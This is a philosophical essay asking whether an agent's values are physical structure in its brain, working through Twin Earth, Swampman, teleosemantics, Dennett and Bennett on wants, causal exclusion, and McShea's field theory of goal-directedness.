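Putnam summed up his argument by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head". A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this misleading. On the review's reading of Burge, the duplicates have different thoughts, and those thoughts are in their heads, but part of what makes them different is outside. Similarly, a banknote can be in someone's wallet even though whether it is genuine depends on who printed it. If Burge is right, values can still be in the brain, but we could not tell which values they are from a description of the brain alone.

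Putnam came to think that the answer depends partly on why one is asking. In his *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), he wrote that he would translate a Twin Earth speaker's "water" as "water". Whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on his reason for translating, since a chemist would need the footnote but a waiter would not.

### Swampman

Oscar and Burge's patient have ordinary pasts, but Donald Davidson imagined a duplicate with none, in a passage that Millikan (2014) quotes in *On Swampkinds*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson thought Swampman could not recognize Davidson's friends,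 because it had never met them, and he did not see how it could have any thoughts.

Karen Neander reaches a similar conclusion, as do Millikan and Papineau, who explain desires by their biological functions. All three hold a teleological theory of content, on which what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) uses the example of a monkey that calls out and other monkeys that respond. The call is about the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. Similarly, thirst would be a desire for water because it led our ancestors to water and so kept them alive.

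Nothing in Swampman has a history of this kind. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) reports Neander's view that Swampman could acquire only "replica-beliefs and replica-desires". On this view, he could not acquire real ones by learning, because learning has to start from perceptual abilities that evolved.

Lalor explains the reasoning with the example of a heart attack. A clot lodges in a man's coronary artery, and at that moment an accidental duplicate of him appears, also clutching its chest. Something is wrong with the man, because natural selection favoured hearts that pump blood and his is failing to. The duplicate has no such fault, because nothing in its past determines what the organ in its chest is supposed to do. Nothing determines what Swampman's brain states are supposed to be about either, so on this view they cannot be right or wrong about anything, and Swampman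 wants nothing.

This is hard to believe given how Swampman behaves. When he is thirsty, he goes to the kitchen. If the tap is dry he tries the fridge, and if the fridge is empty he goes next door. We can predict all this by supposing that he wants a drink. Unlike the woman who tends to stutter, he looks for another way to get the drink when the first one fails. So Swampman has values in the thin sense.

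Millikan and Papineau reply that their theory is empirical, and that intuitions about imaginary cases cannot refute it. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, and nobody thinks they were wrong because the imaginary substance XYZ also seems like water. Fred Dretske offered a case, described in Dan Ryder's *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, in which intuition may favour their side. A whirlwind happens to assemble an exact copy of Dretske's Toyota. The needle on the copy's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but the gauge does not have the function of indicating how much fuel is left, so according to Dretske it does not represent the amount.

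The comparison with water seems weaker than it first looks. Being H2O explains what water does now, such as when it freezes and what it dissolves. Selection explains how Davidson's thirst mechanism came to exist, but Swampman's present structure already accounts for everything he will do in a given environment. The selection account may well be right about what a state is supposed to do, which is how we tell a broken thermostat from a collection of parts. But that is separate from what an agent's behaviour steers towards, and Swampman's behaviour steers towards a drink even though he has no history of selection.

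Ryder accepts that Swampman's states have no true or false content, but argues that Swampman still has perceptions, beliefs and desires. He bases this on a theory that the cortex builds a model of regularities in the world and uses it for both perception and action. In perception, the senses set some parts of the model and the model fills in the rest. In action, the brain starts from a current need and a high level of satisfaction, and the model fills in how the world would have to be. For example, someone who wants warm water at a particular rate of flow can use the model to work out how far to turn each tap.

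Swampman's brain does the same, so he has states that play the role of desires. He also has an inner structure that matches the layout of Davidson's house, but he lacks the history that would make it a model of that house. Ryder compares it to a rock on a hillside that happens to be shaped like the house. A hiker could use the rock to work out the layout of the house, but the rock does not represent it. For practical purposes, we can still assign content to each of Swampman's states by seeing what he applies it to. We can say that he opened the door because he wanted to see his mother, although he has never met her.

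On Lalor's account, which falls between the two sides, Swampman wants nothing for an instant and then begins to want things. Suppose that Davidson is about to wave away a fly when Swampman appears, so that Swampman's hand starts to move as well. Swampman will keep waving only if there is a fly near him too. Lalor thinks that if there is one and Swampman's eyes follow it, the states controlling his hand are now about the fly, even if they were about nothing a moment earlier. But if something moved Swampman from planet to planet so fast that he never finished a single act of perception, his states would not be about anything. A man with an ordinary past who made the same journey would still be thinking about flies.

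The traveller's thoughts depend on where he has lived rather than where he is now, whereas the switch's effect on a room depends on what it is connected to at the time. Even if both examples show that structure is not enough, they do so for different reasons.

### A vending machine moves to Panama

Dennett also thought that what a state is about depends on what it is for, and he illustrated this with a vending machine. The machine was built to take American quarters, but it also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which it cannot distinguish from them. In the United States, a balboa counts as a fake coin, and the machine makes a sort of mistake when it accepts one. Its owners later move it to Panama, where balboas are the right coins and quarters count as fakes, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett attributed the difference to what the owners want the machine to do, regardless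 of how common each coin is. He thought that natural selection plays a similar role for people and animals.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Jonathan Bennett found three flaws in this example. One is that the owners' wishes are not facts about the machine's origins. The owners can change their minds, so accepting a certain kind of coin can go from being a mistake to being correct. An animal's evolutionary past cannot change during its life, so Dennett's theory does not allow the same switch in an animal.

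Bennett thought the machine's simplicity was probably a more serious problem. He held that we may speak of an agent's wants only when doing so groups together behaviours that no single mechanism groups, and the machine falls far short of this condition. We can therefore say that the machine never makes mistakes without having to say the same of animals.

His other complaint was that the machine has no goal. A thermostat has at least the outline of one, since it does something that tends to bring about a result. The vending machine does nothing to get coins into itself. If its goal were to get rid of bottles, quarters and balboas would serve equally well, and it would be no mistake to accept either. Bennett thought it frivolous to say its goal is to please its owners.

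These criticisms seem right. The lack of a goal matters most here, because the machine does not steer towards anything in either country. Moving it changes which coins it would be a mistake to accept, but it does not give one structure two different values. The switch connected first to a heater and then to an air conditioner is a better example of that.

### Facts about the animal alone

Dennett rejected the view that an animal's beliefs and wants are facts about the animal alone. On that view, as Bennett puts it, we could in principle discover them "by attending to that animal and nothing else at all". Bennett also rejected the view, but he thought Dennett had combined two separate reasons for doing so.

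The reason Bennett accepted is that wanting involves an animal's relations to its environment. To say what an animal wants now, we need facts about how it has moved, will move and would move in various kinds of environment, and what the results would be. He added that these facts bear on what the animal wants, not just on our evidence about it.

He rejected the idea that wants must derive from the purposes of something else, such as a designer or, in a looser sense, evolution. People attributed thoughts and wants to one another for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. So we can have reason to say that an animal wants something without assuming anything about its origins.

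Dennett argued that we need evolution to explain mistakes. Suppose an animal snaps at flies and sometimes at windblown bits of bark. It may want flies and mistake the bark for a fly, or it may want anything small and dark and make no mistake. To decide, Dennett would ask which result natural selection favoured, while Bennett would look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways but ignores every other chance to eat bark, it probably wants flies.

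Bennett did give evolution a smaller role. If an animal has found food by running, swimming and climbing, we need some reason to expect that it will also dig for food. Otherwise its earlier successes could be a coincidence. Natural selection can supply the reason, because animals inherit many mechanisms for getting food from ancestors that survived by using them. Learning can supply it too, and Bennett saw no confusion in the idea of an animal that learns but did not evolve. Swampman would be such an animal, so on Bennett's view he could apparently want food, provided that he can learn how to get it.

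Bennett's first point also does not imply that duplicates can want different things. We can't explain solubility without mentioning liquids, but a sugar lump in a desert is just as soluble as an identical lump beside a teapot. If wants depend only on what an animal would do in various environments, duplicates always have the same wants, just as they have the same solubility. Duplicates can differ if wants also depend on what the animal has done and will do. Bennett mentions past, future and hypothetical behavior together. The fly-eater's dispositions are enough to distinguish a desire for flies from a desire for anything small and dark, but not from a desire for some other species, on another planet, that the animal would treat in exactly the same way.

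### One rule, two liquids

Philosophers who think structure fixes values can reply that Oscar and his double have something important in common. Putnam himself distinguished "narrow" psychological states, which require only that the person who has them exists, from "wide" ones. Ordinary jealousy is wide, because being jealous of someone implies that they exist. To make it narrow, we would have to redescribe it so that a person could be jealous of a hallucination. Putnam saw no point in this unless psychologists could use narrow states to find useful laws, and he thought three centuries of failure were strong evidence that they could not.

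But Oscar and his double behave alike, and defenders of narrow content say that what the two men share explains why. This narrow content can be described as a rule that picks out different things in different places. Suppose both men use "water" for the liquid that fills the lakes where they live, and neither liquid exists on the other planet. The following table shows what each man's word applies to.

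| Where the speaker lives | On Earth | On Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | The liquid in the lakes | Nothing |
| Twin Earth | Nothing | The liquid in the lakes |

The top row gives the wide content of Oscar's word, which is H2O on both planets, and the bottom row gives the wide content of his double's word, which is XYZ on both. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows what they have in common, since each man's word applies to the liquid in his own lakes. Philosophers call this a two-dimensional account because what the word picks out depends on both where the speaker lives and where we look. If *f* is the shared rule, then *f*(Earth) = H2O and *f*(Twin Earth) = XYZ. The two men's structure fixes *f*, but what *f* picks out also depends on the planet.

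The same approach handles Burge's patient, whose rule could be that "arthritis" refers to whatever the doctors around him call "arthritis". He has this rule in both communities, but it picks out a narrower class of ailments in one than in the other. Similarly, Putnam's rule could be that "elm" refers to whatever the experts around him call an "elm".

The rule also has to be about something. If what "lake" and "liquid" refer to depends on the surroundings too, the same problem arises for the rule. Joe Levine suggested that even in an alien environment Swampman might be able to think about a watery substance, if not about water. Lalor answers that people can do this only because they can already refer to something real, such as water itself or a clear liquid, and use it to specify the substance. If Lalor is right, there may be no purely inner rule.

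### One brain in two settings

June Ku's answer to this difficulty is that the rule can start from the agent's own sensations. This answer came up in the comments on Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2021. Ku proposes to work out people's values from a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it, so that an AI could be given those values as its goal.

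A commenter objected that desires are about the real world, not only about the brain. The commenter's first example was a thermostat whose switch might be connected to either a heater or an air conditioner. Without knowing the connections, one could not tell whether two thermostats had conflicting goals. The commenter then imagined a new superintelligence. If the first human it met was "wireheaded", with a brain artificially stimulated to produce pleasure, it might conclude that humans value pleasurable brain states. If it had first met humans in their ancestral environment, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food or healthy babies. The commenter pointed out that the brains are "basically the same" in both cases.

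The thermostat is a better example than the two humans, who are not duplicates because artificial stimulation changes the state of the brain. The story about the humans also concerns what an observer would conclude after seeing people in only one setting. Similarly, someone who saw the switches set to 26°C and 30°C only in winter would not have noticed that they differed. Ku's method covers how a brain would respond to all possible inputs, so it should not matter which human the superintelligence met first.

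Ku replied that the simplest systems with beliefs and desires refer only to their own sensory states. A more complex system can refer to things outside it if it reasons in the right way. For example, its behaviour may make more sense if we interpret it as thinking about "the cause of this and that sensory state" than about the sensory state alone. The owner of the ring, who would refuse a drug that made her falsely believe she still had it, seems to want more than an experience. On Ku's view, the difference between wanting the ring and wanting the experience of having it is in her brain. What her thoughts refer to depends on the world, but the rule that determines this does not, and it is the rule that explains her behaviour.

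*Desire homuncularism* similarly suggests that desires built out of many simpler desires are more firmly connected to the world, as the beliefs of Dennett's enriched thermostat were. Someone could, in a sense, satisfy a company's desire for profit by falsifying a spreadsheet, but to satisfy a volunteer club's desire by deception, they would have to deceive each member separately.

The commenter accepted much of Ku's reply but asked who the explanation would be better for. A being with perfect knowledge of someone's brain could use physics to predict which button the person will press, without mentioning wants. If the right content is the one that explains behaviour best, we still need a standard for judging explanations. The commenter would want such a being to use the person's own standards. This brings Ku's view closer to the interpretationist answer of Davidson and Dennett.

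Ku's method, described in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, also has to look outside the brain eventually. To compare different people's values, it first replaces the expressions in each person's brain with the things in the world that they refer to. This seems unavoidable, since someone who wanted to give Oscar and his double what they want would have to find out what is in the lakes.

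### The object of a desire and its strength

In all these cases, the object of the desire may differ between duplicates, but its strength seems to stay the same. Suppose Oscar values a drink at 10 and the walk to the well at −2, and the chance that the well is full is *q*. He will go if 10*q* − 2 is greater than 0, which means *q* must be above 0.2. His double does the same calculation with XYZ in place of water and gets the same answer. If the double valued the drink at 20 instead, he would go whenever *q* was above 0.1. If *q* were 0.15, he would go and Oscar would stay at home, so they would not be duplicates.

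The same holds for Swampman. Millikan, Papineau and Neander can deny that his thirst is a desire for water, but it gets him out of his chair as readily as Davidson's would have.

Duplicates also have the same dispositions to act, if we describe those dispositions as dispositions to move in certain ways under certain stimuli. If we include the results of the movements, Oscar is disposed to drink water and his double to drink XYZ. That difference comes from the lakes, however, and would disappear if the two men changed places.

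Physical duplicates can want different outcomes even when they are in the same room. Suppose two exact duplicates of Ana sit at opposite ends of a kitchen table with one cup of tea between them. Both reach for the cup, because each wants equally strongly to drink the tea herself. If a value is an outcome, their values differ, since each wants a different person to drink the tea, but if a value is a rule such as "I drink the tea", they have the same value. They would not be in conflict if both wanted Ruth to have the tea. A complete scan of either brain could show that its owner wanted the tea for herself, but we would also need to know which Ana she was to know which outcome she was trying to bring about.

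## Whether calling values physical structure explains behaviour

If "her values" just means whatever physical structure in a person produced her act, then saying that she acted on her values gives no reason to expect that act rather than another. For example, Ruth opened a bottle of wine while Ana made tea. Someone who thinks that values are physical structure might explain the difference by saying that each woman acted on her values. Under this definition, that means Ruth opened the wine because of whatever made her open it. This is true, but it would have been equally true to say that she acted on her values if she had made tea.

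The definition also covers too much. If Ruth opens the bottle because someone has threatened her, some structure in her still turns the threat into hand movements. If she trips on the stairs, her weight and the position of her feet are also structure, so the definition implies that she values falling. Ordinary talk about values is more informative. "She opened it because she likes wine" suggests that nobody forced her and that she did not mistake the bottle for cider. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", but even that explanation implies that the opium is responsible rather than the sleeper's surroundings. "Whatever structure made her do it" does not even distinguish Ruth's contribution from that of her surroundings, because surroundings also affect what people do through their structure.

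Dennett discussed an absurd case of this kind, in which we suppose that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett objected that we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose a belief and a desire to match that.

Other beliefs and desires would fit the lectern's behaviour just as well. It might want to be in Paris and believe it is already there, or want to leave and believe the door is locked. If two porters carry it into the corridor, it will stay there, and we can say that it now believes the corridor is the centre of the world. Nothing anyone did to the lectern could show that we were wrong about what it wants.

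### Preferences inferred from choices

Decision theory may seem open to the same charge. If an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing their expected value. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, an online dialogue, one speaker complains that people infer preferences from choices, forget they have done so, and then explain the same choices by saying that the agent did X because it has "an X-shaped value".

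This complaint is fair when the choice we want to explain is our only evidence for the preference. But suppose all we know about Ana is that she takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. We can infer that carrying it is a fifth as bad for her as getting wet, so let the harms be 2 and 10. Now give her a damaged umbrella that keeps her dry only half the time. If the chance of rain is *p*, carrying it prevents an average harm of 10 × 0.5 × *p*, which is more than 2 when *p* is above 0.4. We would expect her to leave the damaged umbrella at home at 30 per cent and take it at 60 per cent. We did not use either choice to work out the harms, so either could show that we got them wrong.

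Even if Ana does as predicted, there may be nothing in her brain that corresponds to the number 10. The same speaker complains that people now treat preferences as things that exist in their own right. The other speaker restates this as the view that preferences are useful abstractions for predicting behaviour and need not match any particular thing in the brain. Good predictions are evidence that Ana steers towards staying dry, but they don't show what in her produces that behaviour.

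Some economists have wanted to avoid explaining behaviour by differences in taste. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) reinterpreted the proverb that there is no arguing about tastes. They proposed treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which people do not argue about because the mountains are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. They thought that assuming different or changing tastes had never illuminated any significant behaviour, and called such assumptions "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures". In their view, economists should keep looking for differences in prices and incomes instead.

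Stigler and Becker's main device was to distinguish what people buy from what they want. A household uses concert tickets, time and skill to produce something it wants, such as music appreciation. Alfred Marshall had written that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to grow. On Stigler and Becker's account, the listener's skill grows while her taste stays the same. Suppose an hour of her time is worth £12 and produces one unit of appreciation when she is 20 but two when she is 40. The cost of a unit has fallen from £12 to £6, so she consumes more of it, as people generally do when something gets cheaper.

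Heroin works the other way round, because past use reduces the euphoria that a dose produces. If each dose produces half as much, euphoria costs twice as much. A user who then consumes only 20 per cent less euphoria needs 1.6 times as many doses. Heroin use therefore grows while the euphoria declines, though the user's tastes do not change. Stigler and Becker inferred that a tax should have a fairly small effect on addicts' use of harmful goods like heroin and a fairly large effect on their use of beneficial ones like music.

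Callahan (2001), in a reply also called *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, noted that if he liked chocolate ice cream last year and vanilla this year, he would ordinarily say his tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker could answer that he has become better at enjoying vanilla. But if the only evidence for this skill is that he now orders vanilla, "skill" explains no more than "taste" did. Musical skill is a better case because we could test whether a listener recognizes a returning theme without asking how many concerts she goes to.

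Stigler and Becker called their hypothesis trivial in one respect, because it only tells economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They wanted readers to judge it by its results. They also said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, a difference people usually attribute to taste. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (Rosenberg, 1985) describes tastes as intractable but indispensable to economics, because preferences and expectations together determine what people choose.

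Even where Stigler and Becker's explanations succeed, they do not show that the difference between two people lies in their surroundings. A listener's musical skill is a lasting change in her, presumably in her brain, so Stigler and Becker have reclassified a difference in structure as a difference in skill. Her past surroundings explain only how she acquired that skill.

### A complete answer that does not help

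An explanation that isn't circular can still be useless. tsvibt (2023) asks what determines a mind's effects on the world, and considers the answer that all of its neurons or transistors do, together with everything in its environment. tsvibt accepts that these are a sufficient cause. But someone who wanted the mind to have different effects would learn only that they should change something about its parts or surroundings. There may be no shorter list of causes, because almost everything in a mind affects almost everything else.

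tsvibt compares this to asking where a computer does addition. The arithmetic unit in the processor is a reasonable answer for small numbers, but adding very large numbers also involves the memory, adding long lists may involve the graphics processor, and all of it depends on the program. If someone handed back the whole computer and said that the addition happens in there, they would be right, but they would not have answered the question. Similarly, someone who asks why you moved your hand wants to hear that you were trying to make a snapping noise. A superintelligent listener could work that out from a list of the neurons that fired, but the list is still not the answer.

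tsvibt also considers the answer that a mind's effects determine its effects. This would be good enough if we could run the mind, see what it did, adjust it and start again until we were satisfied. But such checking is impractical even for many simple programs. Ten different numbers can come in 3,628,800 orders, and twenty can come in more than two quintillion, so nobody can check that a sorting program works by trying every case. We have to understand how it works.

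tsvibt is looking for something in the mind that is small enough to get hold of and that determines most of the mind's effects. The dial on a thermostat is like this, if the thermostat controls a heater. Someone who wants a warmer room can turn the dial and ignore the other parts. tsvibt admits that a mind may contain nothing similar. A tendency or an equilibrium, rather than a component, may also determine the mind's effects.

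This is a stricter standard than predicting behaviour. In an earlier essay, tsvibt noted that a good description of an agent's values might not show how to change the agent so that it pushes the world in a different direction. For example, the costs we worked out for Ana's umbrella predict what she will do, but a surgeon who wanted her to mind the rain less could not use them to decide where to operate.

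### Many ways of getting food

Chemical explanations of behaviour are deeper and more precise than explanations that cite wants. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett asked why we should not always prefer the chemistry. His answer was that wants can group together pieces of behaviour that have nothing else in common. Another answer is that we often do not know the chemistry, but that alone would make wants only a stopgap.

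He described a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This may get it food, but everything it does is one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, so we gain nothing by saying that it wants food. Another animal gets food by running, climbing, digging, swimming or keeping still, and it responds to many different sights, sounds and smells. These stimuli do not resemble each other, and the movements use different muscles. In each case, the animal has evidence that some action will get it food, and it takes that action. We cannot describe what these cases share without mentioning food.

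According to Bennett's unity condition, a system has a goal only if some class of its responses falls under a single account in terms of that goal but under no single mechanical generalization. The thermostat fails this condition because "it tries to keep the room near 68°F" covers nothing that "the switch closes at 66 and opens at 70" leaves out. In such cases, Bennett thought we should reject the goal account as false. That goes too far for values in the thin sense, since the thermostat does steer towards a temperature. But the condition does identify when it is useful to mention a goal. Someone who knows about the switch learns little from hearing the thermostat's goal, while someone who knows all of the second animal's reflexes still learns a great deal from hearing its goal.

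The condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has found it. Bennett used the example of a chameleon that seems to want the fly it catches with its tongue. He thought we would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" if we discovered that a simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's direction explained every catch.

Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still want them. Bennett replied that such an animal can meet the condition if it makes the same movement in response to many kinds of clue. If it makes only one kind of movement in response to only one kind of clue, he did not think there was any strong intuition that it wants anything.

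The condition also helps to decide between different wants. Suppose a monkey that gives a leopard warning cry wants the other monkeys either to climb trees or to believe that a leopard is nearby. If it also cries when they are already in the trees, it may want them to have that belief, but it could also simply want them to be in trees, whether by climbing or by staying there. Bennett would credit it with a want about beliefs only if its cries had nothing simpler in common. He doubted that we would ever have such evidence about a nonhuman animal.

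Meeting the unity condition is still not enough for an explanation. Bennett imagined a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They happen to be all the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. "Joe hates cities with wards" is an accurate summary, but it does not explain why he hates Detroit or suggest that he will hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal might contain many mechanisms that all happen to get it food. "It wants food" would then be accurate, but we could not use it to predict anything new.

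Bennett therefore required that the pattern support predictions, which a common cause for all the mechanisms would not guarantee. If a single bad dream had made Joe hate both Detroit and Chicago, we still could not have predicted one hatred from the other. The animal must have the mechanisms because they get food, which either evolution or learning alone can ensure. We can then predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow", including in ways we have never seen it use.

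A want can still be physical. Bennett described an agent with goals as "a tight cluster of a large number of mechanisms". He pointed out that the mechanisms could share most of their matter, and suggested that genuine wanting might require some overlap between them. But a mechanism belongs to the cluster because it gets the animal food where it lives. Digging, for example, gets food from loose soil but not from solid rock. A list of the mechanisms would describe only structure, but to explain why each one is on the list, we would have to mention the animal's surroundings.

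### The Martians and the stockbroker

Some beings might have no use for Bennett's groupings. Dennett discusses Robert Nozick's objection about Martians who understand us as easily as engineers understand thermostats. They can track every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average, without supposing that anyone wants anything. If cleverer observers can predict us without referring to our wants, those wants may seem to be only a convenience for less clever observers.

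Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. But the market would have reacted in much the same way if he had placed the order with any of countless other movements, or if someone else had placed it. To understand the market, one has to see that all these movements are ways of ordering the shares.

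He also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to buy wine on the way and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction but has to calculate, among many other things, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision.

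Dennett acknowledged that a Martian who enters a contest already treats its opponent as having beliefs and a desire to win. He thought this showed that the Martians must have the concepts of belief and desire, even if they failed to apply them to us.

The example shows that the pattern is real, but it is less clear that there is any fact the Martians could not find out. They could repeat their calculation with a different broker, or with the same broker using a different telephone, and see that the market closed at the same level. After enough calculations they would know which changes matter, and they would have discovered the pattern, whatever they called it. Talking about wants gives the human this same information in a usable form.

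The pattern also extends beyond the broker's brain. The same finger movements would not buy shares if the telephone were disconnected or there were no stock exchange. Even a perfect description of the broker would leave out part of what makes the movements an order for shares.

### Whether wants cause anything

A real pattern may still not cause anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. She also eats it because motor neurons released chemicals that made her arm muscles contract, and those events had earlier physical causes. If the physical causes were enough to move her arm, her desire for the peach seems to have contributed nothing.

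Jaegwon Kim used this to argue against philosophers who think mental states depend on physical states but are not identical to them. In a passage that *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes, he holds that an event can have only one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined, like the death of a man shot by two assassins at the same moment. It is hard to believe that everything people do on purpose is overdetermined. So if Jennie's want is not a physical state, it apparently does not cause her to eat the peach.

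Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, asks whether the argument would also rule out every cause above the level of fundamental physics. If Jennie's want causes nothing because her neurons already cause her behaviour, then her neurons may cause nothing either, because the particles that make them up already cause it. The same reasoning would imply that bricks never break windows, and most people would doubt Kim's principle before accepting that.

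Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit tried to show that a want can explain behaviour even if something else causes it. One of their examples is a glass flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule causes the crack by striking the glass hard enough. But if that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have cracked the glass, because the water was boiling. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that suitable electrical events happen in the machine but does not itself move the electrons. Jennie's want would similarly ensure that some series of events in her nerves and muscles gets a peach to her mouth. If the bowl had been on her other side, she would have used different muscles to get the peach.

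Kim's supporters can reply that this supports their view, because if Jennie's want only ensures that something else moves her arm, the want itself doesn't move it. That seems right, but it is an objection to a claim about causes, not one about explanation. Someone who knows that Jennie wants a peach knows that moving the bowl would not have stopped her and that telling her the peaches were wax probably would have. They could not learn this from a list of the neurons that fired unless they could also work out what would have happened in those other cases.

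Dretske defended the causal role of wants and beliefs in a different way, by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. The triggering cause of a furnace coming on at six o'clock is that the room cooled and the contacts in the thermostat closed. The structuring cause is that an electrician wired those contacts to the furnace, which is why closing them turns on the furnace instead of opening the garage door.

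Dretske thought that learning connects an animal's brain states to its movements, much as an electrician wires a sensor to a device. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Learning connects a state of the rat's brain to pressing the lever because that state indicates that the light is on. From then on, the state triggers the movement. For Dretske, the fact that the state indicates the light explains why it makes the rat press, so what the state means helps explain the behaviour.

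Critics object that once the connection is in place, the brain state will move the rat's paw in the same way whatever it used to indicate. A physical duplicate of the rat with no past, like Swampman, would press the lever too. Dretske could reply that explaining behaviour means explaining why one thing triggers another, and that this takes us back to the rat's training. That explains well how the rat came to press levers when the light is on, but it does not show that what the state means helps to move the paw today, any more than the electrician, who may have died years ago, helps to turn on the furnace.

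### What makes an identity informative

Someone who accepts the identity claim has a simpler answer to Kim. If Jennie's want is a state of her brain, the two are a single cause with two names, so neither makes the other redundant. But this brings back the worry that the claim is empty. If we identify the brain state only as whatever made her eat the peach, we learn nothing from being told that it was her want.

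Temperature shows how an identity can be informative. People measured temperature with thermometers before physicists had a good theory of molecules, and physicists can describe the motion of molecules without mentioning thermometers. The claim that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules' motion links the two, and it could have turned out false. It implies that molecules move twice as fast when the absolute temperature is four times as high, which experimenters can check by passing a beam of gas through slots in spinning discs. It also explains why a bicycle pump warms up, since the molecules bounce off the advancing piston faster than they hit it. None of this would follow if physicists had defined molecular motion as whatever makes a thermometer rise.

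A claim that identifies an agent's values with a physical structure needs two descriptions of the same thing. One can be what the agent steers towards across varied circumstances. The other has to describe a structure that a scientist could find without watching what the agent pursues. For example, the claim that wants are events in a particular brain system has this form, whether or not it is true.

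Dan McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argues in *Machine wanting* (2013) that wants are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions, so no chain of pure logic can end in a want. In *Recent Research*, he proposes that everything with a goal has the same basic structure, a small entity inside a larger field that directs it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the target ship. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, the sound still surrounds it, so it can correct itself.

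*Upper-directed systems* (McShea 2012) uses this structure to explain why such systems return to their course after an error and find the same course from different starting points. *Freedom and purpose in biology* (McShea 2016) adds that the field must leave the entity enough freedom to stray, but not so much that it would not come back.

We can sometimes find the field without looking at the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Field goals* gives the example of a sunflower that follows the sun across the sky. A gardener could measure the sunlight where no sunflower is growing, and shade a plant to see whether it stops turning. The claim that sunlight guides the turning could therefore prove wrong. It is at least incomplete, because young sunflowers also turn back from west to east at night, without any sunlight to guide them.

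The sunflower and the torpedo are guided by things outside them, sunlight and sound. Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* that to make sense of a system's goals, we need to consider fields as well as the system's mechanisms. If they are right, we could not work out which ship the torpedo was heading for from a complete description of the torpedo alone.

People are different on McShea's account, because the field that directs them is internal. He proposes that the want itself is the field, probably some kind of neural field, and that the smaller things it directs are thoughts and behaviours. The field therefore doesn't come from the peach in the way that the sound comes from the ship. He describes this part of the theory as speculative. McShea (2016), in *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, says that very little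 is known about wanting, "neurobiologically or otherwise", except that it is directed at goals.

If the only way to find the field is to notice that a woman's thoughts keep returning to food, then "a field directs her thoughts" explains no more than "she wants food" does. But McShea's proposal has some content, because it requires the field to be larger than whatever it directs and to allow that thing some freedom. Suppose neuroscientists found a widespread pattern of activity that persisted while a hungry woman's thoughts wandered from food and came back to it. If suppressing the pattern stopped her thoughts from coming back, that would support McShea. Finding that a few cells direct activity across much of the brain would count against him. His claim about human wants could be tested in principle, but nobody yet knows how to do it properly.

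### A test for identity claims

To test a claim that a value is a particular structure, one needs a way to tell whether an agent has the value without looking for the structure, and a way to find the structure without looking for the value. If either is impossible even in principle, the claim is empty. If both are possible, the claim should imply that the value and the structure always occur together, so finding one without the other would count against it. The best evidence comes from cases that nobody used in forming the claim, especially experiments that change the structure but not the agent's surroundings.

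Biologists have proposed similar standards for talk about goals. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, judge such talk by whether it is testable and leads researchers to discover new capabilities. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* treats it as useful when it is a good shorthand for how a system might work or suggests new hypotheses, even if physics and chemistry could in principle explain everything the system does.

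The following table applies the test to four claims.

| Claim | How to find the value | How to find the structure | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's liking for wine is whatever made her open the bottle | See what she chooses on other evenings | No way apart from the act itself | Nothing |
| The lectern's wish to stay put is its weight | No way apart from its staying put | Weigh it | Nothing |
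| A person's want is a neural field | See what the person pursues when obstacles get in the way | No method yet, though the field must be larger than what it directs | A few cells directing activity across much of the brain |
| A thermostat's valuing 20°C is its dial's being set to 20 | Measure the room in different weather | Read the dial | A dial set to 20 in a room that goes to some other temperature |

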